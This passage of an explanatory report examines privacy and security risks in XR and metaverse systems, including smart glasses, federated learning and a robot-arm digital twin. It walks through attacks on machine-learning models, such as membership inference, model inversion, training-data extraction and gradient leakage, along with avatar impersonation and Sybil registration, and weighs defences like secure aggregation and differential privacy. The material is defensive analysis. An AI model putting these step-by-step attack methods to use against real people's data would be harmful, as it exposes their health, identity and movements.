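Also in September, Meta announced that it would extend Private Processing, a system it had built for WhatsApp, to the glasses. The system runs AI models in trusted execution environments so that Meta cannot read the data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, describes how a request travels:

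1. The glasses fetch anonymous credentials at random times. These show that a request is legitimate without linking it to the wearer's account.
2. A relay that another company runs forwards the request to a gateway, which selects a protected environment.
3. The glasses check the environment's hardware and software against a public ledger. Meta can add entries to the ledger but cannot remove them. If the check fails, the glasses refuse to connect.
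4. The environment decrypts the data and runs the model.
5. If a feature needs the data later, the environment encrypts them with a key from the user before they leave. Meta stores only the encrypted version.

The first two steps make it hard to target one person. An attacker who had taken over one server could not easily route the fitter's requests to it, because the system that assigns the server does not know which requests are the fitter's. The last step protects against a breach, since a thief who copied the data Meta stores would also need the users' keys to read it.

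Private Processing does not cover everything the glasses send. Pogorelec mentions live transcription, contextual search and long-term recall as uses for it. Days after the announcement, The News International was still describing a Meta help page under which Meta could store and review pictures from visual questions, so at least some requests are evidently still handled without Private Processing. The system also does not protect people in the picture who never consented, and it can't remove data from models that Meta has already trained.

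The hardware has limits too. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the original version, notes that AMD does not count certain side-channel attacks as failures of its technology. In these attacks, a program on the same machine infers secrets from traces such as which parts of a shared memory cache are in use. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors do not encrypt their own memory or the links between processors that work together. Meta considers both hard to tap because of how the chips are packaged and how fast the data moves. The glasses may use newer processors.

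*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit of the WhatsApp version by the security firm Trail of Bits, listed more than twenty findings. It found that the attestation did not tie the environment to Meta's own machines. A genuine AMD chip might therefore have passed the check in an attacker's workshop, where the attacker would have the physical access that recent attacks on such chips require. The audit also found that outsiders could not rebuild the system's software image from its source. The ledger shows that Meta has published the fingerprint of an image, but it is harder for outsiders to find out what the image does if they cannot reproduce it. Meta has revised the white paper twice since the audit and may have fixed both problems.

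The glasses also keep data for longer than Private Processing for WhatsApp, which loses access to messages when a session ends. An attacker who breaks into Private Processing later therefore cannot read messages from earlier sessions. The glasses need a history to answer questions such as where the fitter left a torque wrench last week, so an attacker who obtained the fitter's key and the encrypted store would get the whole history.

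### Was this person in the training data?

A person who suspects that a company trained a model on their recordings may be unable to show it. Soares quotes the activist Theresia Crone as saying that this is "really difficult to prove". Membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's data was used to train a model, could supply some evidence, but it can also harm people. If a company trained a tremor detector only on people with Parkinson's disease, anyone who can show that the technician's recording was in the training data learns that the technician has the disease.

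The attack relies on models usually doing slightly better on examples they have seen. An attacker who has a candidate recording first trains many reference models on similar data, half of them with the recording and half without. They measure how large an error each model makes on it, which gives one range of errors for models that saw the recording and another for models that did not. Then they measure the error s of the target model and compute the likelihood ratio

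Λ = p(s | recording in the data) / p(s | recording not in the data)

Suppose a gaze model's error on the technician's recording averages 1.0 degree when the recording was in the training data and 1.6 degrees when it wasn't, and both sets of errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. If the target model's error is 1.0 degree, the ratio Λ is e², or about 7.4, in favour of membership. If the error is 1.3 degrees, Λ is 1, which favours neither conclusion. The attacker chooses a threshold for Λ and classifies any recording above it as part of the training data.

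With a high threshold, the test misses most members but wrongly flags few non-members. Suppose the attacker applies it to 100,000 people, and it detects 5% of members and flags 0.1% of non-members.

| | Half were in the data | One in a hundred was |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Members flagged | 2,500 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 98% | 34% |

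The test flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, so a positive result multiplies the odds that someone was in the training data by 50. That result is nearly conclusive if half the people tested were in the data, but probably wrong if very few were. A negative result changes the odds very little. If half the people were in the data, someone the test doesn't flag still has a 49% chance of having been a member.

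Average accuracy hides this leak: with equal numbers of members and non-members, the test is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, yet it identifies 2,500 people almost with certainty. Carlini, Chien and colleagues made this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), which introduced the likelihood-ratio attack in this form. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 8.4% of the members for a model trained on photographs in ten categories and 27.6% for one trained on a hundred categories. The second model had only a tenth as many examples of each category, so it depended more on each one.

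Large language models are harder targets. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues attacked models with up to a billion weights. In realistic settings, the attack scored a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A language model typically trains on each text once or a few times, among billions of words. A gesture model that trains many times on recordings of a few dozen people is probably closer to the photograph models, although these experiments did not use headset data.

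An attacker can combine evidence from several recordings of one person. Ten independent recordings, each with a ratio of 1.5, would give a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But recordings of one person are not independent. The model may do well on all ten because it learned from someone else who moves the same way.

The attack also takes a good deal of preparation because it requires a recording of the target, similar data from other people, and enough computing power for the reference models. Beat Saber players have published such recordings themselves. The technician could use their own recording, but would also need access to the company's model and some idea of how the company trained it. A court could reasonably ask for the recording, access to the model and the training details.

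### Getting recordings back out

Unlike membership inference, which tests a recording the attacker already has, reconstruction tries to produce one the attacker doesn't have. In one version, the attacker starts with a random image and repeatedly changes it to make a face-recognition model more confident that it shows a particular person. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) did this with models trained on pictures of 40 people. The results were blurred, but skilled crowd workers could use them to pick the right person from a line-up with up to 95% accuracy.

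Such an image is closer to an average of what the model associates with a name than to any one photograph, but it still gives the attacker a picture of someone's face that they did not have before. The method works best when each category is one person, as in a model that unlocks a headset for its owner. A gaze model has no category for the technician, so the attacker has nothing comparable to maximise.

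Another version recovers an input that a device has just processed, even if no model was trained on it. To save bandwidth, a headset may run the first layers of a model and send the intermediate numbers to a server instead of the eye image. If the layers turn two brightness values a and b into 2a + b and a − b, and the server receives 7 and 2, it can solve for a = 3 and b = 1. Real layers discard some information, so the attacker searches for an image that would produce the same numbers, favouring images that look like eyes. Sending the output of a later layer usually makes this search harder because more information has been discarded, but the headset then has to do more of the computation.

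Extraction attacks target models that generate text, images, sound or movement, some of which have memorised individual training examples and can reproduce them. The attacker generates many outputs and looks for ones that recur almost unchanged, since outputs that weren't memorised would vary. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They took the 350,000 most frequently duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, and found 109 near-copies, including photographs of named people.

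That is about one image in 3,200, even among images the model was trained on many times. Extraction is therefore a poor way to steal a particular person's picture from a large general model. It may work much better on a model, such as a lifelike avatar or a voice clone, that a company has adapted to a few minutes of one person's data. An avatar model trained on twenty pictures of the technician's face has to learn that face, so a resemblance alone isn't a leak. But if the model also reproduces the bedroom behind the technician in one of the pictures, it has leaked a detail that wasn't needed to create the avatar. Anyone who obtains the model can also make the avatar say things the technician never said, without extracting any pictures.

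### What federated updates give away

Chen and colleagues explain that the updates headsets send in federated learning are mostly model parameters or gradients. A gradient lists how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Many researchers consider sending only updates enough to protect privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Temporal Graph Learning with Digital Twin-Guided Adaptive Deception* (2026), Haider, Shah and colleagues say the core guarantee of federated learning is that raw data never leave the device.

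The guarantee is real but narrow. A thief who breaks into the server finds no recordings, and no contractor can label what never arrived. But an update can contain the recording in another form. Take a tiny model that predicts reach from two measurements:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If d is the rate at which the error changes with the prediction, the gradient is d × x₁ for the first weight, d × x₂ for the second, and d for the constant b. Suppose the technician's eye height is 1.62 metres, the distance between their hands is 0.45 metres, and d is 0.2. The headset sends 0.324, 0.09 and 0.2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 1.62 and 0.45 exactly.

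Averaging over many recordings mixes the values, and deeper networks do not allow such a simple division. Zhu, Liu and Han showed a more general attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker makes up an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until that gradient matches the one the device sent. They recovered recognisable faces and other small images. The attack becomes harder when an update covers many recordings or many training steps. A dishonest server has an advantage because it chooses the model it sends out, and can design one whose updates keep individual recordings separate.

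Haider and colleagues apply federated learning to a system that uses digital twins to detect attacks on medical devices. It reaches 99.48% and 99.61% accuracy on two network traffic datasets, but these figures don't measure how much an observer could learn from the model updates that clients share. The experiment on the first dataset has three clients, which is realistic for a few hospitals or plants but gives each client little anonymity.

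Federated learning also leaves the finished model open to the other attacks. If the updates produce much the same weights as training on a central server would, the model will memorise much the same information about the technician. A system described as private because the raw data stay on the user's device is therefore protected from little besides a breach of the central store.

### Adding up updates without reading them

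Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, and one device adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. Suppose headsets A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 2, and B and C share 6.

| Headset | Computes | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 7 + 2 | 12 |
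| B | 5 − 7 + 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 − 2 − 6 | −4 |

The three messages add up to 12, the same total as the original updates, but each message looks random to the server. If a headset lost its connection halfway, its masks would remain in the sum, so the devices also share backup pieces of their secrets, which the remaining devices can use to remove those masks.

Secure aggregation barely changes the model's accuracy, because the sum is the same apart from rounding, but it requires more communication. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) reports 1.73 times the original traffic for about a thousand users who each send about a million numbers.

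Secure aggregation stops the server from reconstructing one headset's recordings from that headset's update. The sum of the updates may still reveal something, particularly if the group is small. If two of three plants share their updates with the server, it can subtract them from the sum to get the third plant's update. A dishonest server could also isolate an update by inventing most of the participants, unless the devices can check that the others are real. Secure aggregation does not protect against membership inference or extraction, since both use the finished model. Hiding individual updates also makes a poisoned update harder to notice.

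### Training with noise

Differentially private training limits what the finished model can reveal about any one person. It changes each training step in two ways. First it clips each person's gradient g to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g)

If C is 1 and the technician's gradient has length 4, the training software shrinks it to a quarter of its length. The software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of people. Clipping limits how far any one person's data can move the model, and the noise hides whether that data moved it at all. With a thousand people in each step, the noise in the average is a hundred times smaller than with ten, so it disrupts training less when groups are large.

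The guarantee has the same parameter ε as the noise on a reported height. It also has a second parameter, δ, a very small allowance for cases outside the ε limit. Together they cap every membership test, however clever:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%. The test in the example above, which has a true-positive rate of 5%, is impossible once ε is below about 3.9. With an ε of 8, the limit given by the formula is above 100%, so it provides no protection at this false-positive rate. Models trained with an ε of 8 often resist known attacks quite well, but the evidence for this comes from trying those attacks, not from the mathematics.

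Training with differential privacy makes models less accurate. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits. It was right 98.3% of the time without privacy, 97% with an ε of 8, 95% with 2 and 90% with 0.5, so even the weakest privacy setting nearly doubled the errors. The loss is larger for photographs. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De, Berrada and colleagues reached 81.4% on ten categories of small photographs with an ε of 8, while ordinary training gives such networks about 95%.

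In 2025, Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. The model showed no detectable memorisation when Google's researchers gave it the beginnings of training texts, which is good evidence that those texts are hard to extract. However, the privacy protection, with an ε of at most 2, considerably reduced the model's ability, to about that of models trained without such protection roughly five years earlier.

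VaultGemma's guarantee, however, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If a headset maker protected each recording this way and held a thousand from the technician, the technician's overall guarantee would be far weaker. To protect the whole person, the maker would have to clip the combined gradient from all of that person's recordings. It would also have to check the model's accuracy for unusual users. The model is often wrong about someone who works in thick gloves, so their recordings produce large gradients, which clipping reduces most. Their accuracy may fall by ten points when the average falls by two.

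Noise cannot stop a personalised avatar from revealing its owner, because a model that came out nearly the same whoever's pictures it was trained on would not produce an avatar that looked like the owner. It makes more sense to keep such a model on the owner's headset or in a protected environment that only the owner can use. For a federated gesture model, the plant could combine noise with secure aggregation, so that the server receives only the sum of the headsets' updates and that sum reveals little about each headset.

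### Deleting a person's influence

Deleting a recording does not delete what a model has learned from it. Meta promises that deleted voice recordings "will no longer be used to improve Meta products", but that promise is about future training. If the technician withdrew consent after the maker had trained a tracking model, the maker would have to change the model itself to remove what it had learned from the technician's data. This is called machine unlearning.

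The sure way to remove the technician's recordings from the model is to retrain it from scratch without them. To reduce the computation this takes, a developer can divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. If all the technician's recordings are in one part, only that part's model has to be retrained. The method saves nothing if the recordings are spread evenly over the 20 parts, because every model must then be retrained.

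Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, also save intermediate versions so that retraining can start partway through. They removed examples 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch for a model of shopping habits, and 2.45 times as fast for one that reads house numbers. For a more complex image model, removal was only 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. Each part also has less data to learn from, which is most harmful when there are few recordings. Requests from 30 people chosen at random would affect about 16 of the 20 parts on average, so a maker who handles requests once a month may end up retraining nearly everything.

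Faster methods adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to do worse on the recordings it should forget. They need little computation, but it is hard to show that they have worked. A membership test that finds nothing is weak evidence when such tests miss most of the data used in training. If the model's error on the technician's recordings is pushed too high, it can reveal that the model was made to forget them.

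Exact retraining protects the deleted recordings from membership inference and extraction attacks on the new model, but it does not protect people whose recordings remain. It can also expose the person whose recordings were deleted, because an attacker who has both versions of the model can look for the recordings on which their outputs differ most. The maker can replace the old version on its own servers in an afternoon, but copies remain on headsets that haven't been updated and with anyone who saved one.

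## How one failure can lead to another

A leaked recording, a delayed digital twin or an old copy of a model can do the most damage outside the part of the system where the problem starts. The table traces three chains of failures through the robot-arm example. "Demonstrated" means somebody has carried out the step, in an experiment or a crime. "Plausible" means results from similar systems make the step likely, and "untested" means there are no such results.

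| Chain | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Someone obtains a colleague's movements, face or voice | Demonstrated |
| Impersonation | A movement-based login accepts an imitation | Demonstrated in one small experiment |
| Impersonation | The technician believes the false avatar | Plausible |
| Wrong labels | The twin falls behind the arm | Demonstrated |
| Wrong labels | Training software stores the twin's old state as a label | Plausible |
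| Wrong labels | The retrained model makes the arm err | Untested |
| Leaked model | An attacker gets a copy of the model | Plausible |
| Leaked model | The attacker uses the copy to compute a misleading input | Demonstrated |
| Leaked model | An altered object fools the camera model at the plant | Plausible |

Nobody seems to have published a case of anyone carrying out a whole chain. If a chain had three steps and each independently worked half the time, the whole chain would work about once in eight attempts. But an attacker can repeat a failed step, and the second chain can happen by accident.

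### Impersonating a colleague

Suppose an intruder wants to appear beside the twin as one of the technician's colleagues and ask for the arm to move somewhere dangerous. The colleague's movements are easy to get, because every device that draws the avatar receives them. Video of the colleague may also reveal some of them. *Predicting 3D Motion from 2D Video for Behavior-Based VR Biometrics* (2025) predicts the path of the right-hand controller from ordinary video of the user's body, with the aim of building better login systems.

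The intruder may then have to pass a login that recognises people by how they move. Jeon, Lim and Kim (2025), in *When (Inter)actions Speak Louder Than (Pass)words*, built one for the Quest Pro that works with three everyday tasks: grabbing virtual objects, pointing at them and typing. The software computes 221 features from headset and controller data. It trains a small classifier on the owner's sessions, using data from four other people as examples of strangers.

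A stricter setting rejects the owner more often but accepts fewer strangers. The equal error rate is the rate at the setting where both mistakes are equally common. After two training sessions, the median equal error rate for 20 people was 0.4% for grabbing, 2.6% for pointing and 0.3% for typing.

In a second experiment, four attackers tried to pass as two victims, whereas the strangers in the first had not imitated anyone. The attackers knew only the victim's height at first, then watched the victim at close range, and finally studied video recordings for 30 to 60 minutes. Those shorter than their victim stood on a footstool. Each figure below comes from 80 attempts.

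| What the attacker had to go on | Grabbing | Pointing | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's height | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Four observations of each task | 16.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Video from several angles | 23.8% | 1.3% | 0% |

Grabbing is the task most like steering a gripper, and it was easy to copy despite its low error rate with ordinary strangers. Most of the attackers who succeeded after watching were about as tall as their victim. Practice may explain some of the increase, since everyone made the attempts in the same order, and two victims are too few to establish a general rate. Still, if a headset allowed three independent attempts, each with a 23.8% chance of success, the attacker would get in 56% of the time.

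XR can also help attackers imitate a user. The review *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* (2024) describes an AR system that helped attackers copy the way a phone's owner touches the screen. Attackers using it got past the phone's behavioural login in 87% of attempts.

Software can reproduce a movement more exactly than a person can. *Towards Zero-trust Security for the Metaverse* (2023) describes an attacker who records a genuine login and plays it back later. The attacker needs a way to feed false data to the login system, which Jeon and colleagues' imitators did not need. But the user cannot keep the movement secret, and changing it is harder than changing a password.

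XR Hub Würzburg's *Motion Passwords* (2024) presents a partial remedy, tested with 48 people. The user writes a secret word in the air, and the system checks both the word and the way the hand forms it. If a recording leaks, the user can at least choose another word.

An attacker who controls the victim's headset can skip the login. In *Inception Attacks* (2024), malicious software runs between the user and the VR apps, so the user unknowingly talks to other people through the attacker's program. The attacker can change what each side hears, and AI voice cloning makes the altered speech more convincing. The main difficulty for the attacker is getting the software onto the headset.

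There is less evidence on whether colleagues would notice a false avatar. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* cites work that imitated someone's appearance with a digital copy of their face and body. In *I don't like my avatar* (2025), people rated realistic and cartoon avatars of real individuals. They consistently disliked their own avatars but were more forgiving of an acquaintance's. The technician might therefore overlook small flaws in a colleague's avatar, but the study did not test whether anyone could spot an impostor. A cartoon avatar is easier to copy because it shows little of the real face.

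The closest real case happened on a video call. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that it had lost about 25 million dollars to fraudsters who used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference in which all the colleagues they recognised were fakes, then made the payments the fakes asked for. An avatar has fewer details to imitate than a video image, so the same trick could plausibly work in a virtual room.

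*MoSign* (Che, Carr et al., 2026) proposes a defence that works during the conversation, after login. The colleague's headset and the plant share a secret key, and the plant sends the headset a fresh random number. The headset computes a code from the key, the number and the current ten-second period, then hides it in the style of the avatar's movements. A replayed recording carries an old code, so the plant rejects it. People without the key see nothing unusual.

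The code has 63 bits. Che and colleagues turned the avatar's movements into video and then estimated the movements from it. A reader with the key still recovered up to 81% of the bits, or about 51, whereas guessing would get 31 or 32 right. The researchers set the system to accept a false user about once in 10,000 attempts, so an attacker allowed 1,000 attempts would have at most a 10% chance of being accepted. The method proves only that the sender has the key, so a thief who picked up the colleague's unlocked headset would pass.

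### One person with many identities

Even a perfect login system cannot detect whether one person controls many accounts. This is the Sybil problem, and it affects any system that counts participants. For example, Proof-of-Consistency, the vote among edge devices, assumes that fewer than a third of the devices are malicious. If there are 20 genuine devices, an attacker who registers ten fake ones controls a third of the total, which breaks this assumption.

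Cao's 2025 thesis gives a commercial example. Some metaverse projects advertise themselves by giving free tokens to every wallet, a blockchain account that holds a user's digital property. Attackers collect the tokens with thousands of wallets, and the thesis puts the losses at millions of pounds. Its proposed solution, Eden, tries to limit each person to one wallet. A registration has five steps:

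1. The user visits an Eden device, a small computer with a webcam, and connects a wallet by scanning a code.
2. The device checks for a live person, who has to pass two of four tests: blinking, opening the mouth, nodding and shaking the head. It then computes a face encoding, a list of numbers that describes the face.
3. The device and the user sign a claim that ties the face to the wallet, with the time and place. The other devices receive the claim and the encoding.
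4. Each device checks the signatures, whether the pairing is unique, and whether the user could have travelled there since the last claim. More than two-thirds of the devices have to approve.
5. The devices score the wallet's past transactions and add points to its "personhood score".

The transaction score uses the wallet's balance, the amount that has passed through it, the number of transactions, and the number of other wallets it has transacted with. A wallet that exists only to collect free tokens usually has little money and has transacted with few others.

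Cao built eight devices and made 100 claims. Recognising the user and sending the claim took about 1.5 seconds, and reaching agreement took about another second. To test the transaction score, Cao simulated 50 wallets that behaved like people, 50 that behaved like bots and 10 unused ones, according to the thesis's table, although its text gives a total of 100. Most of the Sybil wallets scored below the threshold of 0.5. But Cao invented the bots' behaviour and chose the features meant to detect it, so the result is weak evidence about real bots. An honest newcomer without any transactions would also look much like an unused wallet.

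The thesis accepts that AI-made videos of invented faces may pass the camera check and relies on the transaction score to limit the damage. If s is that score, from 0 to 1, the formula gives a wallet this many points in each round:

points = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 0.5))) + 0.5

The thesis gives the range as 0.5 to 1.5 points, but the formula yields 0.88 for the worst possible wallet and 1.12 for the best. A fake identity that gets past the camera therefore earns at least 78% as much as an ideal user, so the formula does little to deter fakes. A steeper curve would separate the two better but would also penalise newcomers more.

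The pseudocode also fails to check whether the same face already has a different wallet, although the text requires this. It checks whether the wallet is new. The plant can avoid all these difficulties because, unlike a public platform, it has a list of its staff and can issue one account to each.

### How a late twin could spoil a model

Training a model to recognise whether the gripper is open takes thousands of labelled pictures. The easiest way to label them is to look up what the twin showed when each picture arrived. If the gripper opens or closes every two seconds and the twin is 200 milliseconds late, a tenth of the pictures get the wrong label.

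These errors are worse than random ones because they all fall just after a change, so the model would learn to report every change about 200 milliseconds late. If the developer labels the test pictures from the same twin, those labels will be late too, and the model will appear accurate. If the twin then relies on the retrained model for the gripper's state, the next set of labels could be even later.

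Experiments with deliberate label flipping show that models learn from wrong labels, but nobody seems to have measured the effect of a late twin. *Towards Zero-trust Security for the Metaverse* considers the effect of wrong labels on a login model trained by federated learning. False data under the technician's name could keep the model from recognising the technician. If the false data resembled a colleague's movements, the model might confuse the two people, which could again allow impersonation. The paper describes these as threats and does not link them to a late twin.

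A fairly simple remedy is for the training software to match pictures and joint readings by time of measurement instead of time of arrival, and to leave out pictures taken close to a change. People should also label the test pictures by hand. Matching by time depends on accurate clocks, so someone who tampers with a sensor's clock could still reintroduce the wrong labels.

### How a leaked model could help an attacker

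An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the model's error. Getting the weights may require a break-in if the model runs only in the cloud, but is much easier if the maker has installed the model on every headset.

In the experiments on cybersickness detection, the strongest attack did much more damage when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but inputs computed on a different type of model still made the detector wrong more often than right. A leak therefore makes the attack stronger, but keeping the weights secret is a weak defence. Replacing a leaked model may not be enough either, because an input designed for the old model may still fool the new one.

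Those attackers could change the model's input data directly. An outsider at the plant would have to change something in front of the camera, where light, distance and viewing angle vary. Researchers have fooled road-sign recognition this way, using stickers designed on a known model, so a sticker on the workbench might mislead the model that locates parts. Whether the arm would then do something dangerous is untested and depends on the controller and any second sensor.

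### Where defences conflict

Adding noise to motion data to hide a user's body size or habits also makes hand tracking less accurate, and it may not prevent the user from being identified. Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people remain identifiable from degraded motion data. A plant that reduced the precision of its tracking could therefore make the gripper less accurate without making users much more anonymous.

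Privacy also conflicts with movement-based login, which works only if people move distinctively. XR Hub Würzburg's *Motion-Based User Identification* (2025) finds that reliable identification within a single application is already possible, and concludes that this is promising for login and a warning about privacy. *MoSign* avoids this conflict by using a key instead of the person's own way of moving. Che and colleagues could still read 99% of the code from VR recordings that had passed through an anonymiser.

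But with *MoSign*, the headset has to process ten seconds of movement before it can send any of it, so the avatar would be ten seconds behind. That delay is acceptable for an identity check at the start of a meeting, but not while the technician is steering the arm.

Proofs of AI inference have a similar limit. If a proof takes ten seconds and an update is due every 100 milliseconds, the plant could prove every update by running 100 provers in parallel. But each approval would still come ten seconds late, and the tip of the arm could have travelled five metres by then.

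When checks are slow, Cao suggests showing updates provisionally and correcting them afterwards. Another suggestion is to reserve the full check for safety-critical data. Both would work for a trade or a change of avatar. With the robot arm, however, the hand's position is both safety-critical and the most urgent item, and a later correction cannot undo a collision.

Cross-checking conflicts with the privacy of bystanders. If four edge devices interpret the same camera image, the face of a visitor in the background reaches four devices instead of one. If each device has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one leaks the image is 3.9% for four devices and 7.7% for eight.

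Eden has the same problem because its devices share the face encoding, though not the video. Each added device makes the vote harder to rig but also gives attackers another place to steal the encoding. For the gripper, the camera's computer could remove the background before sharing the picture, but Eden cannot remove the face because that is what the devices compare.

### Are these systems riskier than ordinary networked software?

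Awadallah, Eledlebi and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-based Cybersecurity for the Metaverse*, argue that combining so many different technologies makes a system more complex and vulnerable, and is likely to magnify existing threats. The argument for added risk can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Metaverse applications collect richer data than ordinary software does, including faces and movements that people cannot replace after a leak.
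2. Their errors can affect bodies and machines directly.
3. Their parts depend on one another so closely that a failure in one easily causes a failure in another.
4. With equally good protection, they therefore put more at risk than an ordinary website or chat program.

The premise about data is well supported for headsets, although phones also hold a lot of private data. The premise about machines holds for the robot arm, which ultrasound pushed off course in every trial, but not for a game.

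When parts of a metaverse application depend closely on one another, an error in one can spread to the others. Jiang and colleagues simulated the effect of their attack on an AI model that reconstructs a whole avatar from tracking data. The avatar's hand began to sway, and the reconstruction was wrong in every sample they tried, so a fault in one user's sensor would change what everyone else sees. Connected parts can also expose one another's errors, for example when joint readings contradict a camera. Close dependence is dangerous mainly when several parts rely on the same unverified source.

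Sceptics can reply that most of these attacks exist only in laboratories. *SoK: Data Privacy in Virtual Reality* (2023) reviewed 74 studies and found 34 attacks, 11 of which were methods developed for other purposes that an attacker could misuse. In 2019, researchers at the University of New Haven attacked a commercial app, Bigscreen. They listened to users' conversations and got into their computers without the users' knowledge, but they did this as a research demonstration.

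The documented thefts are much more ordinary. Awadallah and colleagues report that phishing attacks in February 2022 stole digital collectibles worth 2.9 million dollars from users of the marketplace OpenSea. According to Cao, Multichain, a service that moves assets between blockchains, lost more than 120 million dollars, allegedly because someone obtained its secret keys. Neither theft involved a headset, an avatar or a digital twin. Private recordings from smart glasses did reach human reviewers in Kenya, but through the manufacturer's own process.

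The lack of known crimes is evidence that the exotic attacks are rare today. It is weaker evidence about the future, because there have been few valuable targets and a victim who walks into a wall may mistake the attack for a headset fault. Apple had to fix the leak of typed text through its avatars even though the only known attackers were researchers.

A further objection is that fewer people are exposed to these risks than forecasts once suggested, because social platforms are moving to phones and headset sales have fallen. This reduces the total harm to society, but it does little to protect a fitter at a plant where a technician already steers a robot arm by headset.

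Stealing a password is also easier than imitating someone's movements. *Predicting 3D Motion from 2D Video for Behavior-Based VR Biometrics* notes that anyone who gets the login details can use the account immediately. The OpenSea theft supports this objection, so a plant should pay first for strong logins, separate accounts and prompt updates. But a stolen account is worth more to the thief if it also gives access to stored movement recordings or control of a machine, so the ease of account theft adds to the risk. Passwords also fail when the rightful user cooperates, as in the paper's example of a patient who logs in to a rehabilitation programme and hands the headset to a healthier friend.

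Industrial equipment has safety controls that do not depend on the metaverse application, which is the best objection to the premise about machines. A light curtain can stop the arm when someone steps within its reach, whatever the twin shows. A properly independent control greatly reduces the chance of injury. It does not prevent a permitted movement at the wrong time, such as one that drops a part, and it may not protect a technician who walks into furniture at home.

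Two real attacks show how far a capable attacker can get. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed recorded readings from normal operation. In 2017 the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The known result was a shutdown.

The two cases weaken the arguments on both sides. They show that safety controls can fail, but both plants were vulnerable without a metaverse application, so conventional industrial software already carries much of the danger to machines. The robot-arm system is clearly riskier than a chat program, but the difference in risk is smaller between it and an ordinary remote-control panel for the same arm. The headset adds tracking data, more companies and more software, and nobody has measured how much these raise the risk.
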